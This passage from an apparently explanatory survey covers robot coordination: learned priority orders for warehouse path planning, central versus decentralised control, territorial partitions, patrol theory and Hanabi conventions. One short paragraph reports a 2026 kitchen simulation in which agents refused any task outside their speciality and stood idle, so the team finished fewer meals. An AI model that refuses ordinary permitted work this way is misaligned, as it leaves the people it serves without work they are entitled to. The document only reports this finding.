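The repair step prevents collisions but doesn't guarantee progress. If robots form a ring and each needs the next one's cell, they may all wait forever. Zheng and colleagues found such deadlocks uncommon in their tests.

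The network learned by reinforcement learning. Its reward after each cycle was

R = −(1/N) × Σ (dᵢ + 1000cᵢ + 1000sᵢ)

where N is the number of robots and dᵢ is robot i's average distance to its goals. The term cᵢ is 1 if the robot's next five planned moves are all waits, and sᵢ is 1 if the planner found no path for it. Both are otherwise 0. The large penalties teach the network to avoid jams and unworkable orders. A version trained to consider only the immediate reward learned faster but ended up with lower throughput, the number of tasks the fleet completes.

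Zheng and colleagues simulated two warehouses. One resembles an Amazon fulfilment centre, with parallel aisles and obstacles on 15.3 per cent of the floor. The other has the general layout of a warehouse by Symbotic, an automation company that employs two of the researchers and helped fund the work. In this second warehouse, obstacles cover 56.6 per cent of the floor, and robots have to pass through narrow cross-aisles between the loading docks and the shelves.

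The table gives the average number of tasks per robot in 800 time steps. Where the planner tried five orders, it used the best one in each cycle.

| Map | Robots | One random order | Five random orders | One learned order | Five learned orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-type | 80 | 28.8 | 30.9 | 30.6 | 31.8 |
| Amazon-type | 100 | 22.5 | 25.9 | 25.6 | 28.8 |
| Amazon-type | 120 | 16.3 | 21.7 | 22.7 | 25.6 |
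| Symbotic | 80 | 15.9 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 18.4 |
| Symbotic | 100 | 10.9 | 11.4 | 13.3 | 15.4 |
| Symbotic | 120 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

Learned orders raised throughput by an average of 25 per cent over random orders with the same number of tries. The gain was 3 per cent for 80 robots on the Amazon-type map with five tries, and 80 per cent for 120 robots on the Symbotic map with one. Extra tries can partly replace learning. On the Amazon-type map with 80 and 100 robots, five random orders did slightly better than one learned order, though they took several times as long to compute.

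The robots follow a central planner in every column, so the gain measures how much capability the robots lose under a poorly chosen priority order compared with a better one. It doesn't measure what they lose by having a central planner at all.

The simple rule of ranking robots with the longest trips first can also improve on random orders, depending on the map. On the Symbotic map, it gave 17.3, 14.0 and 9.9 tasks per robot, which is close to the results for one learned order and better for 100 robots. On the Amazon-type map, it did worse than random orders for 80 and 100 robots. Zheng and colleagues compared the rule only with the best of five learned orders, which beat it on both maps.

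They also compared their system with the strongest search methods, allowing each of them one second per planning cycle. WPPL, which won an international robot-routing competition in 2023, starts from a PIBT plan and repeatedly replans for small groups of robots.

| Map | Robots | Five learned orders | WPPL | Priority-based search | PIBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-type | 80 | 31.8 | 29.7 | 22.1 | 21.2 |
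| Amazon-type | 100 | 28.8 | 26.6 | 4.9 | 18.6 |
| Amazon-type | 120 | 25.6 | 23.6 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| Symbotic | 80 | 18.4 | 16.3 | 20.8 | 5.2 |
| Symbotic | 100 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 3.7 |
| Symbotic | 120 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

On the Amazon-type map, learned orders were 7 to 8 per cent ahead of WPPL. On the Symbotic map, priority-based search was 13 per cent ahead with 80 robots, but it ran out of time as more robots were added. With 120 robots, learned orders were 13 per cent ahead of WPPL, but results varied by more than that between runs.

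An operator can also choose how many robots to run and how far ahead to plan, and the advantage of learned priority orders shrank when each method had its best settings. On the Amazon-type map, the fleet completed 3,364 tasks with learned orders, 3,170 with random ones and 3,132 with WPPL. On the Symbotic map, it completed 1,740 with learned orders, 1,666 with priority-based search and 1,611 with random orders. Learned orders therefore led to 6 to 8 per cent more completed tasks than random ones in a well-adjusted warehouse, and many more in an overcrowded one.

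### How the network clears a jam

Zheng and colleagues ran the Symbotic warehouse with random priority orders until a jam began to form, after 30 of the 160 planning cycles, and then switched to the trained network. Throughput began to rise again about 15 cycles later. The network gave high priority to robots deep inside the jam and low priority to those at its edge, which then backed away from their goals and opened the aisle for the others. Random orders rarely produce this behaviour, because the robot blocking the exit is as likely to get the higher priority as the one trapped behind it.

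However, with 120 robots crowding the Symbotic map, even the best of five learned orders left at least one robot without a path in 97 per cent of cycles, compared with 99 per cent for random orders. The repair step had to handle those cases.

### Conditions the network had not met

Zheng and colleagues trained the network with 120 robots and a 20-step planning window, then tested it under distribution shift by changing one condition at a time without retraining.

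With different numbers of robots, the network did about as well as networks trained for those numbers. On the Amazon-type map, priority-based search was slightly better when there were few robots. As the number of robots grew, total throughput fell under random priority orders but kept rising under learned ones. With shorter and longer planning windows, the network remained competitive on the Amazon-type map. On the Symbotic map, it overtook the other methods when the window was long.

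Zheng and colleagues then tested the network on four altered versions of the Symbotic map, which had shorter aisles, longer aisles, swapped incoming and outgoing docks, or the two kinds of dock alternating along the edge. The network beat random orders and priority-based search on all four, with the largest gains where the changes made congestion worse.

These maps all had to be the same size because the network stores what it has learned about each cell separately. A bigger warehouse would need a new network, and training took up to four days. The simulated robots also carried out every move on time. Zheng and colleagues leave random delays to future work.

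### Doing without a central planner

Measuring the cost of central planning requires a comparison with robots that decide for themselves. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a basic difficulty for such robots, using two that must swap ends of a corridor with a side cell. At one point, exactly one robot should go while the other waits, and it doesn't matter which. Under three earlier learned policies, the robots chose independently, and about half of their joint choices were valid. Half is the highest success rate possible when two robots choose independently and are equally likely to go.

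Vyaltsev and colleagues had the robots exchange provisional choices and revise them before moving. After four rounds of messages, 95 per cent of the joint choices were valid, and after 12 rounds 99.9 per cent were. The robots decided each time who would go first, without a ranking set from outside.

In larger tests, each robot saw an area of 11 × 11 cells and exchanged messages with at most 12 neighbours. No central program corrected their moves. The robots solved every test problem with 192 robots in a warehouse and 92 per cent of those with 256 robots on city maps. On the problems they solved, their total travel time was typically 0.6 to 10 per cent higher than a central search planner's, depending on the type of map. Restricting the robots' autonomy through central planning therefore improved performance on these problems. However, the robots had first learned by copying expert solutions.

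Most of the impressive results for learned policies come from systems that keep some central control. On another set of 1,600 problems, Vyaltsev and colleagues' policy solved 1,598, while the best search planner, with up to ten minutes for each problem, solved 1,569. In these tests, a version of PIBT with a view of all the robots corrected moves that would have led to collisions. Vyaltsev and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the system centralised. With the same help, the policy brought more than a million simulated robots to their goals in large mazes, while PIBT alone got 89 per cent of them there.

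*Deploying Ten Thousand Robots* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a similar mixture. Every robot runs the same network, which takes in the robot's surroundings and messages from nearby robots and imitates the moves of a search planner. PIBT then resolves conflicts. With 10,000 robots on six maps, throughput was on average 16 per cent higher than with the best search method and 138 per cent higher than with Follower, the best earlier learned policy. Follower has no central program to resolve conflicts, and robots that would collide stay where they are.

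*Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (Choe, 2026) tested these methods again, along with a new one in which a single network directs all the robots. The table shows how many goals 10,000 robots reached per time step.

| Method | Who decides | Warehouse | Berlin street map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choe's network | one network for all robots | 42.3 | 33.0 |
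| Jiang and colleagues' best version | each robot, with central correction | 42.3 | 30.0 |
| WPPL | central search | 42.8 | 19.9 |
| PIBT | step-by-step priorities | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Follower | each robot | 8.5 | 8.8 |

Follower falls far behind, but the gap isn't a fair estimate of how much performance robots lose without central control. Its designers tested it with at most 256 robots, and Vyaltsev and colleagues' newer policy came much closer to central planning in smaller warehouses. The other rows show that learning and central control are separate. Choe's method is both learned and central, and it takes less than a hundredth of a second per step.

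*PRIMAL3* (He, Duhan and colleagues, 2026) likewise combines a learned policy with PIBT, for up to 100,000 robots. On random maps, it succeeded about as often as leading search planners. According to the paper, if PIBT starts afresh at each step, it keeps no record of which robots have been waiting, and the same ones may repeatedly have to give way. *PRIMAL3* therefore records waiting times and combines them with learned priorities and each robot's distance from its goal.

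### One-way streets in a warehouse

Jiang and colleagues also tested a restriction much like the one-way streets in Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic law. It encouraged robots to travel in alternating directions along neighbouring rows and columns. The planner counted a step against the traffic as three ordinary steps on random maps and as 100,000 on warehouse maps, which practically forbade it there. The table shows goals reached per time step by 10,000 robots.

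| Map | Method | Without streets | With streets | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | PIBT | 19.4 | 39.3 | −19.9 |
| Warehouse | learned policy with PIBT | 27.3 | 42.2 | −14.9 |
| Random, 20% obstacles | PIBT | 29.1 | 25.6 | 3.5 |
| Random, 20% obstacles | learned policy with PIBT | 44.0 | 32.4 | 11.6 |

The streets doubled PIBT's throughput in the warehouse, where they matched the layout of the aisles. On the random map, even the mild version reduced throughput, and the reduction was larger for the better policy.

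Choe's network had no such rule, but one-way traffic emerged in the narrow passages of a simulated warehouse with 400 robots. When the network considered only the next step, robots entered a passage from both ends, met and turned back. When it considered four steps, traffic in one passage ran almost entirely in one direction. Across all the passages, the share of robots that turned back fell from 12.3 to 7.1 per cent, and throughput rose from 8.4 to 9.2 goals per step. Unlike painted arrows, the preferred direction can change with the traffic. But on extremely crowded floors, throughput dropped abruptly because the robots still chose incompatible moves and the simulator cancelled them.

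## Robot teams divided into territories

A partition keeps robots in separate parts of a floor so that they seldom meet, whereas streets and priorities help them share it. The main purpose of a partition is to reduce interference, the time and effort that robots lose by getting in each other's way. In *Interference as a Tool for Designing and Evaluating Multi-Robot Controllers* (1997), the roboticists Goldberg and Matarić proposed measuring interference to decide how a team should work.

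Interference matters more as a team grows. *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots* examines two tasks. In the first, robots only pick up objects, and the group's total output rises with its size, although interference affects the gain. In the second, robots also carry the objects to a home location, which is harder for a large team because every robot eventually needs to use the same small area.

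### Four robots collecting pucks

In *Robust Behavior-Based Control for Distributed Multi-Robot Collection Tasks*, Goldberg and Matarić used four real robots to test two ways of reducing interference. They spread 27 small metal pucks over an 11 × 14 foot enclosure, and the robots had to bring 14 of them to Home, a quarter circle of 2-foot radius in one corner. The robots searched by wandering at random and steered away from anything their sensors detected ahead.

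At first, all four robots ran the same program and ignored each other except to avoid collisions. They collided most often near Home, where several tried to deliver pucks at once. Goldberg and Matarić wrote two variations of the program to prevent these collisions.

In the first, the "pack", robots deliver one at a time, with priority set by a fixed ranking. A robot that finds a puck stops and listens on its radio for about six seconds. If no other robot is delivering, it broadcasts a request to deliver and waits about ten seconds more. It then sets off unless a higher-ranked robot has broadcast the same request.

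The second variation, the "caste", combines a partition with assigned tasks. Three robots search for pucks and drop them at a line a short distance from Home. The fourth stays behind the line, sweeps up the pucks and takes them into the corner.

The table gives averages over five trials of each version.

| | Undivided team | Pack | Caste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deliver 14 pucks (seconds) | 549 | 1,081 | 1,447 |
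| Collisions per trial | 16.4 | 12.6 | 20 |
| Collisions per minute | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Share of time spent avoiding things | 27% | 22% | 32% |
| Total distance driven (feet) | 475 | 623 | 1,227 |

Both restrictions reduced collisions near Home and cut collisions per minute by more than half. But the pack took 532 seconds longer to finish the job than the same robots left undivided, and the caste took 898 seconds longer. Because of the extra time, the pack's total collisions fell by only about a quarter, and the caste's total was higher than the undivided team's.

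The robots in the undivided team had little to gain from taking turns, because they spent part of their avoiding time avoiding walls rather than each other. Goldberg and Matarić assume that avoiding walls took the same share of time in every version. On that assumption, taking turns in the pack freed only about 5 per cent of the robots' time, and the robots lost far more by waiting. The lowest-ranked robot in the pack drove 112 feet in 18 minutes, while each robot in the undivided team drove about 120 feet in half that time.

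Goldberg and Matarić don't explain why the caste was so slow. The robot near Home may have been a bottleneck, since a puck counted only once it reached the corner. The distances are consistent with this, because the three searchers each drove about three times as far as a robot in the undivided team, while the robot near Home drove no further than one. The caste also had one fewer searcher, and two robots had to handle each puck.

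Goldberg and Matarić recommended the pack where collisions could damage equipment and the undivided team where time or energy is scarce. They rejected the caste on every criterion. However, they tested only one way of dividing one floor, and they note that moving Home to the middle of the enclosure would also change the amount of interference.

In *Too Many Specialists*, Panny, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) found similar bottlenecks in a simulated kitchen. Some agents refused any task outside their speciality. An agent that would only grill, for example, stood idle when it could have helped with other work. When all the agents were this strict, the team finished significantly fewer meals. The loss was smaller if the specialists also contacted others on their own initiative, because they found suitable work earlier.

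### When a robot breaks down

Most trials with Goldberg and Matarić's robots included several failures. Even a build-up of static electricity could crash a robot's computer. After each failure, the rest of the team had to work without the robot until a person restarted it.

When a robot broke down in the undivided team, the others carried on. The pack needed an extra rule, because a robot that broke down while delivering would otherwise have kept the others waiting forever. Such a breakdown happened to a dominant robot at least once in every trial. Under this rule, the others treated a long radio silence as a sign of failure and went back to deciding who should deliver next. If the radio had stopped working completely, every robot would have treated all the others as broken, and the pack would have behaved like the undivided team.

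In the caste, the searchers kept working when the robot near Home failed, but no pucks could reach the corner, so the team could not finish until someone restarted that robot. Goldberg and Matarić suggested that a searcher could take its place, but they did not build this. It would have required every robot to carry the programs for both jobs.

In *Territorial multi-robot task division*, Schneider-Fontán and Matarić (1998) gave each of four robots of the same model its own territory. If one malfunctioned, the system resized the territories so that the team could still complete the task. They also found that dividing the space worked less well as the group grew. One likely reason is that robots that stay in their own territories have to pass objects to each other at the borders. A puck from the far end has to cross every border on its way home, and each additional robot can add another border.

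*On foraging strategies for large-scale multi-robot systems* examines how far to divide territory among hundreds of simple robots. Its controller has a setting that ranges from an undivided team to a "bucket brigade", in which robots pass objects along a chain. In thousands of simulations, methods surprisingly close to the undivided one could improve both performance and reliability if they included limited rules about which robots may use which space. If the same holds for real robots, a designer may need only a little partitioning to get most of the benefit.

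### Patrolling in regions or in a circle

Patrolling robots have to keep revisiting the same places. A common measure of their performance is worst idleness, the longest time that any place goes without a visit. Chevaleyre (2004), in *Theoretical Analysis of the Multi-agent Patrolling Problem*, modelled the area as a network of places joined by paths, where the length of a path is the time a robot takes to travel it, and compared two kinds of patrol. In a cyclic patrol, all the robots follow one closed tour of the whole area, spaced roughly evenly along it. In a partitioned patrol, each robot tours its own region.

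The best strategy for a single robot is to repeat the shortest closed tour that includes every place. If that tour takes time ℓ and r robots share it, one of them visits each place about every ℓ/r.

In one of Chevaleyre's examples, two robots patrol six places arranged in a ring, each one step from the next. If the robots follow each other around the ring, three steps apart, they visit every place every three steps. If a designer instead assigns three neighbouring places to each robot, each robot has to walk to the end of its row and back, so it visits the places at the ends only every four steps. The partition makes the longest wait between visits one step longer because it stops the robots from completing the ring.

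Chevaleyre proved a general limit on how much a partition can help:

worst idleness of the best cyclic patrol ≤ worst idleness of the best partitioned patrol + 3 × length of the longest path between neighbouring places

The proof turns any partitioned patrol into a cyclic one:

1. Take the tours of the separate regions and link them into one long tour. The links add at most two longest paths per robot.
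2. Place the robots along this tour. They have to start at places rather than at points between them, so the spacing may be uneven by up to one more longest path.

A partition can therefore do much better than a shared tour only if the network has a long path. Chevaleyre's example is two triangles joined by a corridor. If, for illustration, each side of a triangle takes one step and the corridor takes ten, a tour of both triangles crosses the corridor twice and takes 26 steps. Two robots sharing that tour have a worst idleness of 13 steps. If each robot stays in its own triangle instead, the worst idleness is 3 steps.

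Chevaleyre concluded that cyclic patrols are preferable unless long paths connect distant regions. This rule of thumb is useful but has small exceptions. If the corridor takes only one step to cross, the shared tour takes eight steps, and the partition still does better, 3 to 4.

The model also leaves out interference between robots. On the shared tour of the two triangles, the robots are half a tour apart, so they enter the corridor from opposite ends at the same moment and meet in the middle. The model lets them pass each other, but in a real corridor one robot wide, they would block each other like the two agents in Altmann and colleagues' doorway. This is another reason to give each robot its own triangle.

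A breakdown has the opposite effect. If one of the two robots on the ring stops working but doesn't block the way, the other robot in the cyclic patrol keeps going round, and worst idleness rises from three steps to six. In the partitioned patrol, three of the six places go unvisited until someone redraws the regions.

Chevaleyre also simulated cyclic patrols on six standard maps with 5 and 15 agents. They did better than a method based on reinforcement learning and two methods that send agents to places not visited for a long time. The simulations did not include partitioned patrols. With many more than 15 agents, all the methods did about equally well. In practice, a cyclic patrol also depends on the robots staying synchronised. Chevaleyre cites an implementation for several robots that needed many changes to achieve this, but the cyclic patrol was still the best method when the noise level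 was low.

### When work moves from one territory to another

A territory also determines how much work its robot gets. The following illustration uses standard formulas from queueing theory and does not describe a robot experiment. Two robots each complete one job per minute on average, and both the arrival of jobs and the time each takes are random. At first, each robot has its own territory, where 0.8 jobs arrive per minute. If λ is the number of jobs arriving per minute and μ the number a robot can complete, the average wait before a robot starts a job is

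wait = λ / (μ(μ − λ)) = 0.8 / (1 × 0.2) = 4 minutes

If the robots instead take jobs from one shared queue, each is still busy for a share ρ = 0.8 of the time, but the average wait is

wait = ρ² / (μ(1 − ρ²)) = 0.64 / 0.36 ≈ 1.8 minutes

The shared queue is faster because neither robot stands idle while a job is waiting, as can happen when each robot serves only its own territory.

These formulas omit interference. The last column of the table assumes that robots sharing the whole floor get in each other's way and work 10 per cent more slowly, completing 0.9 jobs per minute each.

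| Jobs per minute in the two territories | Wait with separate queues (minutes) | Wait with a shared queue | Shared queue with interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 4.0 and 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 9.0 and 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 1.0 and 0.6 | grows without bound, and 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 |

In the first row, a slowdown of 10 per cent is enough to make territories the better choice. If interference slowed the robots by 20 per cent, they could only just complete jobs as fast as they arrive, and the wait in the shared queue would grow without bound.

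The ranking changes again when demand shifts between the territories, even though the total number of jobs stays the same. The partition was slightly better for the demand it was designed for, but in the second row its average wait rises to about 6 minutes, while the shared queue's stays at 4.2 minutes even with interference. In the third row, jobs arrive in the first territory as fast as its robot can complete them, so random backlogs tend to persist and the average wait keeps growing.

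Territories do have an advantage if one robot breaks down. In the first row's case without interference, separate queues keep the average wait at 4 minutes in the working robot's territory, while jobs in the other territory get no service. With a shared queue, the remaining robot completes 1 job per minute instead of 0.8, but 1.6 arrive, so the wait grows for all jobs. A designer who must protect one area from trouble in another may prefer territories even though the team gets less done.

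### Robots that decide when and where to divide

A fixed partition requires the designer to predict both the amount of interference and the distribution of work. Alternatively, the robots can decide for themselves whether to split the task into stages. *Task partitioning in swarms of robots* (Pini, Brutschy and colleagues, 2011) tested this in simulated foraging, under some conditions in which splitting helped and others in which it did not. The swarm performed well in both because it split the task only when this was advantageous. It also changed its strategy when conditions changed during a run. Its choice of strategy depended on the number of robots, as one would expect if interference grows with group size.

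Kobayashi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness*, simulated robots that divide a patrol area without being assigned territories. The robots patrol an open grid and must also carry reports to a base station with a limited radio range. Each robot chooses its next cell by weighing how long it estimates nearby cells have gone unvisited against how urgently it needs to report.

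The division develops from a rule about who reports:

1. While a robot is out of contact with the base, its reporting priority rises at each time step, up to a maximum. A high priority makes cells near the base more attractive.
2. When two robots meet, they exchange what they know about the grid. The one that contacted the base more recently takes over the other's duty to report.
3. The other robot's priority drops to zero, so it is free to patrol further away.

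A robot that has just been near the base is therefore likely to go back there. Over time, some robots patrol close to the base and carry messages, while others explore distant areas. This division of labor is wanted coordination, and it is emergent because all the robots run the same program. In the simulations, robots using this method visited all parts of the grid more often than robots using existing methods, and they kept the base better informed. Kobayashi and colleagues also report that the method coped with limited communication and robot failures. The division doesn't depend on any one robot, whereas Goldberg and Matarić's caste depends on the single robot near Home.

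Robots can also keep explicit borders and move them. *Distributed Coverage Control on Poriferous Surface via Poly-Annulus Conformal Mapping (2026)* describes a simulation in which six agents divide a surface with holes into regions of equal workload. Halfway through one test, three of the agents stopped working. The remaining regions expanded automatically to close the gap, and the three working agents settled into new positions. If the total workload stayed the same, each of them then had twice as much to do.

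Redrawing borders also takes work. In *MDCPP (2025)*, a planning method for robots that must cover every cell of an area once, a robot requests a new division when it has fewer than a set number of cells left. A higher threshold makes robots start sharing the remaining work earlier, but it requires more communication and computation. The planner guarantees full coverage only if every robot keeps working. A robot that breaks down may be unable to report that its cells need to be reassigned.

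Farinelli (2017) compared assigning robots their places during a patrol with planning the patrol in advance. In realistic simulations, assigning places during the patrol improved performance. Where robots were likely to get in each other's way, methods that used more information to coordinate did better than simpler ones. The methods also worked on three real robots in an office.

The gains from adapting can be modest. *Practical Handling of Dynamic Environments in Decentralised Multi-Robot Patrol (2025)* compares patrols that adjust to a changing environment with patrols that ignore the changes. Neither kind divides the area into territories. A simple method of adjusting reduced average idleness by 6.6 per cent, and a more elaborate one reduced it by 8.0 per cent. Robots with complete knowledge of the changes reduced it by 15.4 per cent, about twice as much as robots that had to discover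 the changes themselves.

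## Playing Hanabi without private conventions

Kobayashi and colleagues' patrol robots could divide their work without instructions because they all ran the same program. Agents from different developers or separate training runs may have learned incompatible habits. Much of the research on this problem uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build a stack in each colour, from 1 up to 5. With two players, each holds five cards and does one of three things on each turn:

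- Play a card. If it is the next one in its colour, it goes on the stack. Otherwise the team loses one of its three lives.
- Discard a card, which earns the team a hint token.
- Spend one of the team's hint tokens, of which it has eight at the start, on a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the partner's cards that match.

The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, or nothing if it loses all three lives.

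Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need to play, so good players infer more from a hint than its literal content. If a partner points out a single red card, for example, the card is probably playable, since the partner would otherwise have little reason to mention it. Researchers call a learned norm that gives an action extra meaning a convention.

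### Familiar and unfamiliar partners

In self-play, an agent plays with the partner it trained with, usually a copy of itself. In cross-play, it plays with an agent from a separate training run of the same method. Suppose one run produces the policies A₁ and A₂ for the first and second player, and another produces B₁ and B₂. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the two scores as

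self-play score = J(A₁, A₂)

cross-play score = ½ × [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

where J is the expected score of a pair. If self-play scores are much higher than cross-play scores, the agents rely on conventions peculiar to their own run.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, tested agents trained by a self-play method called SAD, which averaged 23.97 points in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. The agents often played cards they had no literal information about, so they must have used private conventions, such as a red hint that means "play your second card". The same hint may mean something else to an agent from another run, and a partner that misreads it can quickly lose the team's three lives.

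*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, explains the problem with a simpler game. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the 1-point levers and always score 1. Agents from separate runs have no way to agree on which of the nine to pull, so they match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one they can both single out without prior agreement. Compared with choosing a 1-point lever, choosing it scores 0.1 points less with a partner from the same training run but, on average, 0.79 points more with a partner from a different run.

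Other-Play, the training method proposed in that paper, leads agents to choose the 0.9 lever. During training, it randomly relabels one player's view of the game in ways that leave the rules unchanged, and it maximises the average of J(A₁, φ(A₂)) over all such relabellings φ. In Hanabi it shuffles the colours, so "red" can't acquire a secret meaning that "blue" lacks.

The shuffling does not remove every convention. Most Other-Play agents learned to name a card's rank when they wanted their partner to play it, although naming its colour would have worked equally well. They averaged only 4.05 points with partners trained to use colour hints for this purpose.

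### Reading a hint literally

Off-belief learning goes further by changing how agents interpret past actions. During training, an agent assumes that a fixed policy π₀ chose all earlier actions and that everyone will play well from then on, using the policy π₁ it is learning. If π₀ acts at random, a hint carries no information about the partner's reasons for giving it.

Suppose an agent's partner hints that exactly one of the agent's cards is green. The green stack has only a 1 on it, and the agent can see no other green cards. Nine green cards are unaccounted for: two each of the 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s, and the 5. Only the 2s are playable, so the card is playable with probability 2/9, or about 22 per cent. Under a convention of naming a card's colour only when it is playable, the probability would be 100 per cent. Without the convention, the agent normally waits for a second hint that the card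 is a 2, so the team uses two hint tokens when one could have been enough.

The assumption about the future gives agents a reason to hint at all. Hu and colleagues show this with a game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point.

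Agents trained in self-play used the lamp, but in some runs it meant "cat" and in others "dog". When Hu and colleagues paired agents from ten runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest −10, for an average of roughly 0. Agents trained to expect a randomly guessing Bob ended the game for 1 point. Off-belief agents removed the barrier and scored 5 with both familiar and unfamiliar partners. They therefore scored 5 points less than self-play agents with a familiar partner, and about 5 more with an unfamiliar one.

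### The operator and why its result is unique

Let h be everything an agent has observed and done so far, and let s be a complete account of the game up to that point, including the hidden cards. B(s | h) is the probability of s given h if everyone had followed π₀. The agent values an action a at

Q(a | h) = Σ B(s | h) × V(s, a)

where the sum runs over all possible s, and V(s, a) is the expected further score if the agent takes action a in s and everyone follows π₁ afterwards. The new policy chooses actions with probability

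π₁(a | h) = exp(Q(a | h)/T) / Σ exp(Q(a′ | h)/T)

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. The temperature T controls randomness. The closer it is to zero, the more reliably the agent takes the action with the highest value.

Hu and colleagues prove that for any π₀ and any T above zero, there is exactly one such π₁. The proof works backwards from the end of the game:

1. When the game is over, there is nothing left to score, so all values are zero.
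2. On the last turn, the value of an action depends only on its immediate reward and on B, which π₀ determines. This settles the values, and with them π₁'s choices on that turn.
3. On the turn before, values depend on B and on π₁'s choices on the last turn, which step 2 has settled. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn.

The argument fails for ordinary self-play, where beliefs about the hidden cards depend on the policy that the agents are still learning. A red hint means whatever the agents have learned to use it for, and many different meanings can be stable. With off-belief learning, two developers who start from the same π₀ and T should arrive at the same policy, so their agents should score as well in cross-play as in self-play.

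The theorem requires players to take turns. If two agents must simultaneously pick the same one of two buttons, off-belief learning is no different from self-play and may settle on either button. Hu and colleagues address this by ordering the choices during training and hiding the first choice from the second agent until both have chosen. The order is fixed, and a different one may produce a different policy.

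When π₀ ignores private information, as random play does, π₁ approaches an "optimal grounded policy" as T falls to zero. This is the best policy for agents that draw no conclusions from their partners' choices. Hu and colleagues call it level 1. Training again with level 1 as the new π₀ gives level 2, and so on.

Conventions return at the higher levels. Level 1 agents name a card's colour first in some situations and its rank first in others, depending on which is more likely to reveal a playable card. Level 2 agents interpret hints with this pattern in mind, and each further level builds on the one below. Since every run starts from the same random play, separate runs should develop nearly the same conventions.

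Hanabi has too many possible histories for an exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to guess the agent's hand as if π₀ had played the game so far. Because the agent learned from simulated continuations with these guessed hands, separate runs differed slightly in practice.

### The cost with two players

The table shows average scores in two-player games. Clone Bot learned to imitate human players from about 241,000 games on the website Board Game Arena.

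| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents, which have no conventions, scored 3.22 points less in self-play than Other-Play agents, or about 13 per cent of the score. They fully identified more than 60 per cent of the cards they played, and the hints this required used up tokens. Late in the game, if they had lives to spare, they sometimes played a card they knew nothing about.

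Level 1 agents scored almost as well with agents from other training runs as with agents from their own, but their cross-play scores were still 0.92 points lower than those of Other-Play agents. With Clone Bot, whose conventions neither kind of agent had encountered in training, Level 1 agents scored 5 points more than Other-Play agents did.

Level 4 agents did better than both. They scored almost as high as Other-Play agents in self-play, 2 points higher in cross-play and about 8 points higher with Clone Bot. Most of the benefit therefore came from controlling how conventions develop, and eliminating them completely was unnecessary.

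### Three players

In three-player cross-play, each team combined agents from three separate runs. The scores with Clone Bot are averages over teams with one copy of it and teams with two.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 22.71 | 22.50 | 14.09 |
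| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.19 | 22.85 | 13.96 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.38 | 23.02 | 13.88 |

Other-Play agents lost 6.62 points when paired with agents from other training runs, compared with 2.37 in the two-player game. Unlike in that game, even level 1 agents, which had no conventions, outscored them in cross-play, by 3.05 points. The gains were smaller when agents played with Clone Bot, and levels 3 and 4 did no better than level 2. Clone Bot was also a weak player, averaging 17.46 points with copies of itself.

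### Later tests

These scores are from 2021 and are weak evidence of how well current AI systems could play Hanabi, but they are still useful for comparing ways of training otherwise similar agents.

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) found in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that agents also develop fewer brittle conventions if their partners keep changing during training. They trained a series of agents, each to play well with the one below it. When they trained one level at a time, the fifth-level agent scored 22.77 with its training partner but 17.04 with fourth-level agents from other runs. When they trained all levels at once, so that the partners kept changing, the scores were 23.47 and 23.16. An agent trained to play with the whole series scored 23.40 in self-play and 23.29 in cross-play. Unlike off-belief learning, this method doesn't need a simulator that can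 replay a game with different hidden cards.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test with human-like partners in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They trained stand-ins for human players on more than 100,000 two-player games from the website hanab.live, then improved the stand-ins by reinforcement learning while keeping their style of play close to the human one. With these partners, level 4 agents averaged 21.04 points, Other-Play agents 13.91 and an ordinary self-play agent 10.16. The language model DeepSeek-R1, now old, scored 5.43, or 9.91 when its prompt described the human players' conventions.

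Off-belief learning used no human games. An agent trained with an imitation of human play did worse, scoring 19.41, when the imitation was based on 1,858 games, but did better, scoring 22.59, when it was based on the full collection. So a designer who has enough records of an agent's future partners can do better by teaching the agent their conventions than by avoiding conventions.

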